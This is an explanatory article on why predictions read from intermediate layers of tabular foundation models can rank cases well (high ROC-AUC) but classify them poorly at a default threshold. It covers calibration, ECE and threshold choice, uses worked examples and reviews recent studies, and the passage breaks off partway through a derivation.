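# Why Predictions from a Model's Intermediate Layers Can Rank Cases Well but Classify Them Badly: Calibration and Decision Thresholds

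## What are ROC-AUC, balanced accuracy, calibration and an intermediate-layer prediction?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as tumours into malignant and benign. A neural network classifier usually computes a number for each case, then turns that number into a decision. The numbers can rank most positive cases (those in the class of interest) above most negative ones even when a large share of the decisions are wrong. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, reported this combination for predictions taken from partway through neural networks that classify the rows of tables.

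### Layers, decoders and probes

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces another list, and the numbers it produces for a given case are its activations for that case. In a transformer, the design used in both current language models and the table classifiers, the layers all produce lists of the same length, and each layer adds its contribution to a running total.

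The table classifiers are tabular foundation models. Their developers usually train them on large numbers of synthetic tables. A user then supplies a new table in which only some rows have labels, and the model predicts the missing labels from the labelled rows without changing its weights (the numbers set during training).

A readout is anything that converts a model's activations into a prediction. Every model comes with one, its original decoder, which its developers trained together with the rest of the network to work on the final layer's activations. The decoder is usually a small part of the model. In TabPFN(v2), a twelve-layer model that Balef and colleagues studied, it has about 156,000 of the 7.2 million weights.

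Suppose a researcher wants a prediction from layer 6 of such a model. The simplest method is to stop after layer 6 and pass its activations to the original decoder, as though they had come from layer 12. The decoder can process them because both layers' lists of activations have the same length, and the method needs no training. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, call it the logit lens, a name from a 2020 blog post on language models by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

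Another method is to train a decoder for layer 6 alone. Balef and colleagues made such decoders by continuing to train the original decoder on synthetic tables, separately for each layer, with every other weight in the model frozen. Training a full set for one model took about 7 to 18 hours on a single graphics processor. Like the original decoder, the new one can be used on any new table without further training.

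A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on one layer's activations to predict a chosen label. Balef and colleagues trained theirs on one table at a time. They could not use the activations of the labelled rows, because the model receives those rows' labels as input and a probe could simply recover them. Instead, they moved half of the training rows to the unlabelled side, ran the model, and trained the probe on the activations of the moved rows, whose true labels they knew. If a probe does well, that is evidence that the layer's activations contain information about the label, but it doesn't show whether the original decoder can use that information.

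### Scores, log-odds and thresholds

In a two-class problem, a readout produces a score for each case, a number that should be higher for cases that are more likely to be positive. The score may be a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Networks generally compute it first on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the common names logit for $z$ and sigmoid for the function that turns it back into a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, 1.39 to 0.8, and −1.39 to 0.2. Many decoders have one output per class, and then the log-odds between two classes are the difference between their outputs.

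A classifier's score becomes a decision when a rule turns it into a class. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, illustrates the difference with the example of estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. With two classes, the rule is a decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. By default, scikit-learn sets it at a probability of 0.5, which is the same as log-odds of 0. With more than two classes, the usual rule is to pick the most probable class.

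There is no general reason to prefer the default threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its running example, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and guidelines often recommend a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour.

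### Ten cases by hand

ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, balanced accuracy measures how well it classifies them, and calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues treat these as separate domains of performance and note that a model can do well in one and badly in another. All three can be worked out from the ten invented cases below, four positive and six negative.

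| Case | True class | Probability of positive | Log-odds | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.62 | 0.49 | positive |
| B | positive | 0.45 | −0.20 | negative |
| C | negative | 0.42 | −0.32 | negative |
| D | positive | 0.35 | −0.62 | negative |
| E | positive | 0.30 | −0.85 | negative |
| F | negative | 0.22 | −1.27 | negative |
| G | negative | 0.18 | −1.52 | negative |
| H | negative | 0.12 | −1.99 | negative |
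| I | negative | 0.08 | −2.44 | negative |
| J | negative | 0.05 | −2.94 | negative |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. A and B each score above all six negatives, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. D and E each score above every negative except C, which gives 10 more. The ROC-AUC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92. A value of 1 means that every pair is ordered correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A pair with equal scores usually counts as half, a convention described in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019).

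ROC-AUC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives above the threshold (on the vertical axis) against the share of negatives above it (on the horizontal axis) as the threshold moves from the top of the table to the bottom. Each negative case moves the curve one step to the right, here by 1/6, at a height equal to the share of positives that outscore that case. For C the height is 2/4, and for each of the other five negatives it is 1. The area is (0.5 + 5)/6 = 0.92, which matches the figure from the pairs. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a short proof of the general case. Since the calculation uses every threshold, ROC-AUC does not depend on any particular one.

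Balanced accuracy does depend on one. At 0.5 the ten decisions fall into the following confusion matrix, a count of decisions by true class.

| | Called positive | Called negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 1 (true positive, TP) | 3 (false negative, FN) |
| Truly negative | 0 (false positive, FP) | 6 (true negative, TN) |

The share of positives that the classifier catches, TP/(TP + FN), is its sensitivity, here 1/4. The share of negatives that it correctly leaves alone, TN/(TN + FP), is its specificity, here 6/6. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

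$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2} = \frac{0.25 + 1}{2} = 0.625$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 7/10. (Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* that officials and funders often use "accuracy" more loosely, for any kind of predictive success, including ROC-AUC.) Plain accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare. If 95% of cases are negative, calling every case negative gives 95% accuracy but, as *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) notes, only 50% balanced accuracy. With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct within each class.

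So one set of scores has a ROC-AUC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 0.625. The two figures are comparable because balanced accuracy is also a ROC-AUC. *Metrics and scoring*, another page of the scikit-learn guide, defines it as the ROC-AUC that results when yes-or-no decisions replace the scores. A is the only case with a "yes", so it ranks above all six negatives, while the other three positives tie with all six. The six correctly ranked pairs count one point each and the 18 ties count half a point each, which gives 15 out of 24, or 0.625.

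Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Its ROC-AUC was 0.91. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.95 and its specificity 0.64, which average to a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases that a well-calibrated two-class model scores near 0.8 should be positive (scikit-learn, *Probability calibration*). A single case is either positive or not, so calibration can only be checked on groups of cases.

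Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram. Cases are sorted into bins by predicted probability, and each bin is plotted as one point, with its average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that are positive on the vertical axis. For a calibrated model, the points lie along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A point above the diagonal means the bin's probabilities are too low, and a point below it means they are too high.

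With five bins of equal width, the ten cases give four points, since no case scores above 0.8. The lowest bin holds G, H, I and J, with an average probability of 0.11 and no positives, so its point lies below the diagonal. The other three points lie above it. In the second bin (D, E and F), the average probability is 0.29 and two of the three cases are positive. Over all ten cases, the average probability is 0.28 and the share of positives is 0.4. ADNEX's probabilities were also too low overall, as there were 23% more malignant tumours among the women than they implied.

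Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n$ the number of cases, $n_m$ the number of cases in bin $m$, $\bar{y}_m$ the share of those cases that are positive and $\bar{p}_m$ their average predicted probability. For the ten cases, the four bins contribute 0.043, 0.113, 0.013 and 0.038, which add up to an ECE of 0.207. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.

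The ECE also depends on how the cases are binned. With two bins split at 0.5 instead of five bins, the ECE of the same ten cases falls to 0.121, because the lower bin now mixes probabilities that are too high (G to J) with others that are too low (B, D and E), and the errors partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) describes this problem and the opposite one, that narrow bins hold few cases and so have more sampling error. Even with a well-chosen number of bins, the usual bound on the estimate's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as much data. An ECE from ten cases can only illustrate the calculation.

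A second version of ECE uses the probability of the predicted class instead of the positive class. Guo and colleagues, who worked mainly on problems with many classes, bin the cases by this probability and compare its average in each bin with the share of correct predictions. On the ten cases, again with five bins, this top-label version gives 0.131, while the positive-class version gives 0.207. Two published ECE values are comparable only if they were computed with the same version and the same bins. Both versions need true labels, unlike prediction entropy, which measures only how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes.

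A useless classifier can have a low ECE. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.7 every time. Its ECE is 0. Giving each of the ten cases above a probability of 0.4, the true share of positives, also produces an ECE of 0. But all 24 pairs are then ties, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5, and every case falls below the default threshold, so the balanced accuracy is also 0.5.

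## Where has ranking held up while balanced accuracy fell?

The most direct evidence comes from the tabular models of the previous section. Balef and colleagues took a prediction after every layer of six such models and measured its ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy. From the middle layers on, ROC-AUC held up while balanced accuracy lagged behind. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, removed up to 96% of the layers from their models and found that both measures got worse, with balanced accuracy usually falling more.

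### Six models, read at every layer

Balef and colleagues studied three versions of TabPFN (v1, v2 and 2.5), TabICL, and two sizes of LimiX. These six models have between 2.4 and 27 million weights. TabPFN 2.5 has 24 layers and the others have 12.

The test data were 49 two-class tasks. Fifteen came from TabArena, a benchmark suite for tabular models, and have between 748 and 10,000 rows. They include predicting which companies will go bankrupt and which bank customers will leave. The other 34 came from PMLBmini, a collection of small datasets with between 32 and 500 rows.

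The researchers passed the activations after each layer to the original decoder and to a decoder they had trained for that layer. The layer-specific decoders reached good ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy in early layers. The original decoder did badly in the first layers, and then its ROC-AUC rose abruptly. From the middle layers on, its ROC-AUC matched that of the layer-specific decoders, but its balanced accuracy remained "substantially lower" until it caught up in a late jump.

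Balef and colleagues plot this gap as curves but don't report its size as a number. Some of the underlying measurements are also coarse. They used ten-fold cross-validation on PMLBmini, so each test fold holds a tenth of a dataset, and eleven of the 34 datasets have 100 rows or fewer. The smallest dataset leaves three or four test rows per fold. In a fold of ten rows, five of them positive, one positive case crossing the threshold changes the balanced accuracy by 0.1. Measurements on the TabArena tasks are steadier because even the smallest task has about 250 test rows per fold.

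### The proposed calibration stage

Other researchers had described language models as working through four stages from the first layer to the last. Balef and colleagues propose a similar sequence for tabular models.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mapping | Turns the encoded table into a form that later layers can use | Predictions from these layers are poor, and skipping one of them does the most damage |
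| Feature engineering and labeling | Builds up features that separate the classes | The layer-specific decoders improve sharply |
| Prediction ensembling | Brings the activations into line with the original decoder | The layer-specific decoders have levelled off while the original decoder is still improving |
| Prediction calibration | Adjusts the prediction for the original decoder | ROC-AUC is high with both decoders, but the original decoder's balanced accuracy jumps and its prediction entropy keeps changing |

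The stages can overlap, and the third is clear only in TabPFN(v2) and TabPFN(2.5). In those two models, the original decoder's ranking keeps improving after the layer-specific decoders level off, so it matches theirs only after the third stage ends.

Balef and colleagues repeated the analysis on six TabArena tasks with more than two classes, where decisions involve no threshold. They describe these results as consistent overall with the two-class results, but again do not give the size of the gap.

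Balef and colleagues also looked for a parallel in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. They tested the four of the six models that can do regression on the six TabArena tasks that fitted the size limits. They measured ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values, and the size of the errors with root mean squared error. Doubling every prediction leaves the rank correlation unchanged but can make the error much larger. Both measures improved quickly in the early and middle layers. In the final layers the rank correlation levelled off while the error kept falling, which they take to mean that the last layers mainly refine calibration.

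### From a low balanced accuracy to poor calibration

Balef and colleagues conclude from the two-class gap that the original decoder's predictions at these layers are "poorly calibrated". They infer this from the decisions, and did not report calibration error for any layer or the balanced accuracy each decoder reaches with a threshold chosen for it.

A well-calibrated model can also have low balanced accuracy at the default threshold. Suppose that 5% of companies go bankrupt, so the prior odds of bankruptcy are 1 to 19. A well-calibrated model gives a company a bankruptcy probability above 0.5 only if the company's accounts raise those odds more than nineteenfold. If few companies' accounts do, the model classifies nearly all companies as solvent, and its balanced accuracy is close to 0.5. On such data, the decoder with the higher balanced accuracy could even be the worse calibrated of the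 two, because its probabilities for the rare class are too high.

Two decoders with equal ROC-AUC can also rank cases differently. Their ROC curves can cross and still have the same area under them, in which case one decoder may separate the classes better around the threshold and the other better elsewhere. Such differences could explain some of the gap in balanced accuracy.

Still, poor calibration is the most likely explanation for the late jump. The cases and the share of positives are the same at every layer, so prevalence alone cannot explain why one decoder's decisions suddenly improve. If the ROC-AUC hardly changes at that point, the simplest explanation is that the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Measuring calibration error at each layer, or tuning a threshold for each layer, would test this.

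### What studies of ranking alone can miss

The same group had earlier run a smaller version of the experiment that measured only ROC-AUC. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2025) applied the original decoder to the intermediate layers of TabPFN(v1), TabPFN(v2) and TabICL on the same 15 TabArena tasks. TabPFN(v2) needed a separate decoder for each layer. With the other two models the loss was not drastic, and the researchers concluded that early exit was feasible without retraining the decoder. Their later results on balanced accuracy limit that conclusion to ranking, since yes-or-no answers from an intermediate layer could still be wrong much more often.

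The same caution applies to the layer-removal experiments in the 2026 study. Balef and colleagues found that skipping a middle or late layer usually had little effect on ROC-AUC, and they suggest that shallower models might do as well. But if the last layers mostly adjust probabilities, as the researchers propose, ROC-AUC is the measure least likely to change when they are removed.

Results from a newer model, TabPFN-3, give partial support. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's original decoder with a linear readout fitted separately at each of its 24 layers. On 72 classification tasks, the original decoder's average accuracy after the third layer was 0.804, against 0.822 for the fitted readout. After the last layer, the original decoder was more accurate, at 0.874 against 0.856. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to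 the true class, so lower is better. Between those two layers, it fell from 0.490 to 0.284 for the original decoder but barely changed for the fitted readout.

The original decoder is at a disadvantage in the early layers of TabPFN-3, and its probabilities improve a great deal with depth. This supports a mismatch between the decoder and those layers, but the experiment doesn't test whether ranking recovers before decisions do, because log loss falls when either ranking or calibration improves, and Gong and colleagues did not compare the two readouts by ROC-AUC or balanced accuracy.

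They also tracked how the original decoder's decisions changed from layer to layer for 105,801 test cases from 272 datasets. After the tenth layer, well before the end, the predicted class differed from the final one in about 12% of cases. These cases were concentrated in harder tasks and among those whose nearest neighbours in the data belonged to another class.

### Decisions after a linear map replaces most of the layers

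To find out how much of a tabular model's depth is necessary, Cannistraci and Vogt replaced consecutive layers with a single linear map, fitted without labels, and left the other layers and the original decoder unchanged. The map replaces half of the layers in the milder version and all but one layer, either the first or the last, in the extreme version, which means 23 layers of a 24-layer model. They tested eight models on up to 171 classification datasets, with three random splits of each. They predicted the most probable class, which in a two-class task amounts to a threshold of 0.5, and did not recalibrate the probabilities.

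Replacing half of the layers changed little, and no model lost more than 0.018 in average balanced accuracy on either two-class or multiclass tasks. The differences are larger when only one layer is kept. The table gives averages over datasets for some of the models.

| Model | Tasks | ROC-AUC, full model | ROC-AUC, one layer kept | Balanced accuracy, full model | Balanced accuracy, one layer kept |
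|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | two-class | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.746 |
| TabFM | two-class | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| TabPFNv2 | two-class | 0.858 | 0.797 | 0.753 | 0.626 |
| TabPFN-3 | multiclass | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| Orion-Bix | multiclass | 0.896 | 0.889 | 0.705 | 0.651 |
| TabDPT | multiclass | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.764 | 0.620 |
| TabPFNv2 | multiclass | 0.928 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.334 |

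On two-class tasks, TabFM, the largest of the eight models with about 1.6 billion weights, lost 0.026 in ROC-AUC and 0.068 in balanced accuracy. A useless two-class classifier scores 0.5 on both measures, and TabFM kept 93% of its margin above 0.5 in ROC-AUC but only 76% in balanced accuracy.

TabFM's plain accuracy fell by only 0.030, from 0.859 to 0.829. The larger fall in balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, suggests that its decisions got worse mainly for the rarer class.

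The gap was wider on multiclass tasks, where TabDPT lost 0.032 in ROC-AUC and 0.144 in balanced accuracy. Cannistraci and Vogt attribute this to small shifts between the probabilities of similar classes, which can change which class has the highest probability without changing the ranking. For at least their three-class clinical datasets, they use a common multiclass version of ROC-AUC that compares each class with all the others in turn. It measures whether the probability of class A is higher for cases that belong to A than for cases that don't, whereas the decision depends on whether a given case has a higher probability for A than for B.

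Orion-Bix on multiclass tasks is one of the closest cases to intact ranking with worse decisions, losing 0.007 in ROC-AUC and 0.054 in balanced accuracy. TabPFN-3 barely changed on either measure, and even on multiclass tasks it lost only 0.030 in balanced accuracy. Cannistraci and Vogt attribute this to its encoders, which process the table before the first replaceable layer and which they think do most of the processing. In contrast, TabPFNv2, the same model as TabPFN(v2) above, ranked cases much worse on multiclass tasks, so the decision rule alone cannot explain its fall in balanced accuracy.

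These results differ from those of Balef and colleagues in two ways. First, ROC-AUC fell in every row of the table, so some of the loss in balanced accuracy may reflect a worse ranking. Second, Balef and colleagues fed activations from an intermediate layer to the original decoder, whereas Cannistraci and Vogt first used the map to convert the activations into an approximation of what the full model would have produced. Cannistraci and Vogt's study is evidence that replacing part of a network can harm decisions more than ROC-AUC, but it is only indirect evidence about predicting from an intermediate layer.

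One of Cannistraci and Vogt's control experiments comes closer to that. They deleted the same layers without putting a map in their place, which amounts to applying the original decoder after layer 1 when the surviving layer is the first one. On the study's eight clinical datasets, TabDPT always kept its first layer, and its average ROC-AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.485, slightly worse than chance. TabPFN-3 kept its first layer in 92% of runs, and its average fell only from 0.908 to 0.880. How well the ranking holds up at an early layer thus depends heavily on the model.

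In regression, with one layer kept, most models' predictions shrank towards the average, which alone would not change their order. But the order also got worse. Across 41 datasets, TabDPT's median rank correlation between predictions and true values dropped from 0.91 to 0.57, while TabICL's dropped only from 0.93 to 0.86. Cannistraci and Vogt conclude that the late layers of a regression model refine the ordering of its outputs, while Balef and colleagues found that the ordering stopped improving before the last layer. The two experiments alter the models differently, so both findings can be correct.

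### Intensive-care patients at a fixed threshold

The largest shift in decisions that Cannistraci and Vogt describe came from predicting which patients would die in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. They also used another intensive-care database, eICU. Between 11% and 14% of patients in the two databases died.

For each full model, they used a separate set of rows to choose the threshold that maximised Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This threshold also maximises balanced accuracy on those rows, because balanced accuracy is half the sum of sensitivity and specificity. They then applied the same threshold to the model with one layer kept, so that any change in the decisions would come from the model's probabilities, not a new threshold.

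Compressing TabPFNv2 raised its sensitivity on MIMIC-III by 0.24 and lowered its specificity by 0.64. Balanced accuracy therefore fell by 0.20, while ROC-AUC fell by 0.057, from 0.773 to 0.716. Among 1,000 patients of whom 120 die, the compressed model would flag about 29 more of those who die and about 560 more of those who survive.

Cannistraci and Vogt call this "a calibration change rather than a ranking one". The direction of the errors fits that description, since a general rise in the predicted probabilities would push both groups of patients over the threshold. But the ranking also got somewhat worse. Because the researchers deliberately kept the threshold fixed, their figures don't show how much of the loss a new threshold would have recovered.

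LimiX-16M's ROC-AUC fell almost as much, by 0.054 on each database, but its probabilities moved the other way. Many fell below the full model's threshold, which lowered sensitivity by 0.28 to 0.37 and raised specificity by 0.11 to 0.19. The compressed LimiX-16M therefore missed many more of the patients who died, whereas the other compressed model raised far too many alarms.

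## How can balanced accuracy fall when the ranking does not change?

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while balanced accuracy depends on which scores exceed the threshold. If every score drops by the same amount, the order stays the same, but some cases can fall below the threshold and be classified differently.

### Why an increasing change of the scores leaves ROC-AUC alone

Let $S_1$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive case and $S_0$ the score of a randomly chosen negative one. With ties counted as half,

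$$\text{ROC-AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_1 = S_0)$$

A strictly increasing function $g$ always gives a higher output for a higher input. Subtracting 3, dividing by 4 and converting log-odds to probabilities are all examples. If we apply $g$ to every score, $g(S_1) > g(S_0)$ exactly when $S_1 > S_0$, and the new scores tie exactly when the old ones did. Every pair therefore counts for as much as before, so the ROC-AUC is the same.

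The whole ROC curve stays the same too. The cases with a new score above $g(t)$ are the cases with an old score above $t$, so each point on the old curve is also on the new one. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, list this invariance as one reason ROC curves are popular. They add that a change in prevalence doesn't move the curve either, because each axis measures a proportion within one class.

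The function must be strictly increasing to preserve the ranking. A function that is flat over some range gives different scores the same value, which creates ties. This is why replacing the ten cases' scores with yes-or-no decisions cut their ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.625.

A fixed threshold corresponds to one point on the ROC curve, and that point moves when all the scores shift. Suppose a readout's log-odds all drop by 3 and its user still calls a case positive at a probability above 0.5, which is log-odds of 0. Only cases whose old log-odds exceeded 3 are now called positive. The curve hasn't changed, but the threshold now corresponds to a point further down and to the left, where sensitivity and the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) are both lower.

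Balanced accuracy can fall to 0.5, the same as for a model that ignores its input, even when the ranking is perfect. If a model separates the classes perfectly and all of its probabilities are halved, its ROC-AUC is still 1. But no probability exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so every case counts as negative, which gives a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, apply the same halving to a tool that sorts people into three risk groups. The tool's ROC-AUC stays at 1, but it puts people into the wrong groups. For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* describes ROC-AUC as a measure of "potential" predictive ability.

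### An example with normally distributed scores

Suppose half of all cases are positive and a model's log-odds are normally distributed in each class, with mean +2 for positives, mean −2 for negatives, and a standard deviation of 2 for both.

Normal distributions are a reasonable model of the scores from some real readouts. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports that linear classifiers trained on gene measurements, on image features and on text features from pretrained networks gave close to normal scores within each class on new cases. A probe is also a linear classifier, but the scores from an original decoder applied to an earlier layer may not be close to normal.

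The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is normal, with mean 4 and variance 4 + 4 = 8. The ROC-AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{8}}\right) = \Phi(1.414) = 0.921$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. At the default threshold, a log-odds of 0, a positive case is classified correctly if it lies no more than one standard deviation below the mean for positive cases. Sensitivity is therefore $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. By symmetry, specificity is also 0.841, and so is balanced accuracy.

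This model is also perfectly calibrated. With equal classes, the true odds that a case with score $z$ is positive are the ratio of the two normal densities at $z$:

$$\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(z+2)^2 - (z-2)^2}{8}\right) = e^{z}$$

The model's score $z$ equals the true log-odds because the class means are $+2$ and $-2$ and the standard deviation is 2 in both classes. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) gives the general result that if calibrated scores of this type are normal in one class, they must be normal in the other, with means of $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a variance of $2\mu$ in both. A mean of 2 therefore requires a variance of 4. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) restates this result and notes that the mean is the only free parameter.

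Now subtract a constant from every score. The ROC-AUC is 0.921 in every row of the table.

| Subtracted from the log-odds | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Threshold that restores 0.841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.933 | 0.812 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.977 | 0.739 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.994 | 0.651 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.999 | 0.579 | 0.018 |
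| 6 | 0.023 | 1.000 | 0.511 | 0.002 |

After a shift of 3, the model misses 69% of the positives and raises almost no false alarms. A case that it gives a probability of 0.047 is actually as likely to be positive as negative, so moving the threshold to 0.047 completely undoes the shift's effect on classification. Adding 3 instead of subtracting it would swap sensitivity and specificity and give the same balanced accuracy.

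Subtracting 1 from every score lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.029, because near the best threshold the true positive rate and the false positive rate fall by almost the same amount. For small offsets, the loss grows roughly with the square of the offset, so halving the offset removes about three quarters of the loss.

Dividing every score by 4 gives means of +0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. No score changes sign, so no decision changes, and both ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy stay the same even though the scores are now poorly calibrated. Cases given a probability of 0.6 are actually positive about 84% of the time.

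At the default threshold, then, the offset lowers balanced accuracy, but a change of scale alone does not. This is because the default threshold is at log-odds of 0, which multiplication does not change. At a threshold of 10%, as in the ovarian tumour example, the original model has a balanced accuracy of 0.721. Dividing its log-odds by 4 puts nearly every case above 10%, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5.

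A given offset does more harm to a readout whose scores are close to 0 than to one whose scores are far from 0. If the scores are first divided by 4, subtracting 0.75 is enough to lower balanced accuracy to 0.651, and subtracting 3 lowers it to 0.5.

Halving the probabilities, as in the earlier example, lowers every score. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.25, which moves the log-odds from 0 to −1.10. Halving is therefore not a change of scale in this sense, and most of its harm comes from the downward shift.

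### How far apart can the two measures be?

Youden's J, which Cannistraci and Vogt maximised to choose their thresholds, is the same as the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Its value at a threshold $t$, written $J(t)$, is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, and

$$\text{balanced accuracy at } t = \frac{1 + J(t)}{2}$$

The best balanced accuracy that any threshold can give is $(1 + J)/2$, where $J$, without the $t$, is the largest gap on the curve. In the normal example, $J$ is 0.683, which again gives 0.841. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores changes the threshold that gives this best value, but not the value itself, because the curve stays the same.

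ROC-AUC can be written in terms of the same gap. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows that it equals one half plus the average of $J(t)$ over thresholds, where each threshold counts in proportion to the number of cases that score near it. For $n$ cases without ties this becomes a simple sum, in which $J_k$ is the gap when the user flags the $k$ highest-scoring cases:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n}\,(J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_{n-1})$$

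For the ten cases A to J, the nine gaps add up to 4.17, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5 + 4.17/10 = 0.917, as before. The largest gap, 0.833, comes from flagging A to E. A threshold of 0.25 would flag exactly those cases and raise balanced accuracy from 0.625 to 0.917.

The curve's geometry limits how different the ROC-AUC and the best balanced accuracy can be. Take any point on the curve, with false positive rate $f$ and sensitivity $s$, and connect it by straight lines to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the two lines is

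$$\frac{fs}{2} + \frac{(1-f)(1+s)}{2} = \frac{1 + s - f}{2}$$

which is the balanced accuracy at that point. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, it lies on or above both lines. The area under the curve is then at least as large, and balanced accuracy cannot exceed ROC-AUC at any threshold.

Gneiting and Vogel prove that an ROC curve is concave exactly when the true probability of being positive never falls as the score rises. If scores are normally distributed within each class, this requires the two classes to have equal spreads, as in the example above. Curves drawn from real samples usually have dents where they are not concave, and a dent can let balanced accuracy exceed ROC-AUC. *The Misuse of AUC* gives an example with five positive and five negative cases. The highest-scoring case is negative, the lowest-scoring one is positive, and in between all the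 positives outscore all the negatives. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.64 and an accuracy of 80%, which is also the balanced accuracy because the classes are the same size.

There is a lower limit as well, and it needs no concavity. The curve never rises more than $J$ above the diagonal. In the top left corner of the plot it therefore leaves out at least a triangle with two sides of length $1 - J$, so ROC-AUC is at most $1 - (1-J)^2/2$. Solving for $J$ gives

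$$\text{best balanced accuracy} \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - \text{ROC-AUC}}{2}}$$

| ROC-AUC | Lower limit of the best balanced accuracy | Best balanced accuracy for normal scores with equal spreads | Upper limit on a concave curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.646 | 0.683 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.726 | 0.768 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.776 | 0.818 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.99 |

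A balanced accuracy somewhat below the ROC-AUC therefore does not indicate a fault. If the scores are normally distributed and the ROC-AUC is 0.90, even the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of only 0.818. But a balanced accuracy below the lower limit shows that another threshold would have done better on the same cases.

Two of the compressed models that Cannistraci and Vogt tested on two-class tasks had a balanced accuracy below the limit, which is the lowest value the best threshold can give at a model's ROC-AUC. With one layer kept, TabFM had an average ROC-AUC of 0.854, which gives a limit of 0.730, but its balanced accuracy was 0.712. For TabPFNv2, the limit was 0.681 and the balanced accuracy was 0.626. The limit also holds for averages over datasets because its formula is convex. The best threshold for each dataset would have raised average balanced accuracy by at least 0.018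 for TabFM and 0.055 for TabPFNv2, though a user would have to find those thresholds without seeing the test labels.

### The best threshold for a calibrated model

For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy is the prevalence. To see why, let $\pi$ be the prevalence and let $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ be the densities of positive and negative cases with features $x$. If a classifier calls every case in a set $S$ positive, its balanced accuracy is

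$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\int_S \big(f_1(x) - f_0(x)\big)\,dx$$

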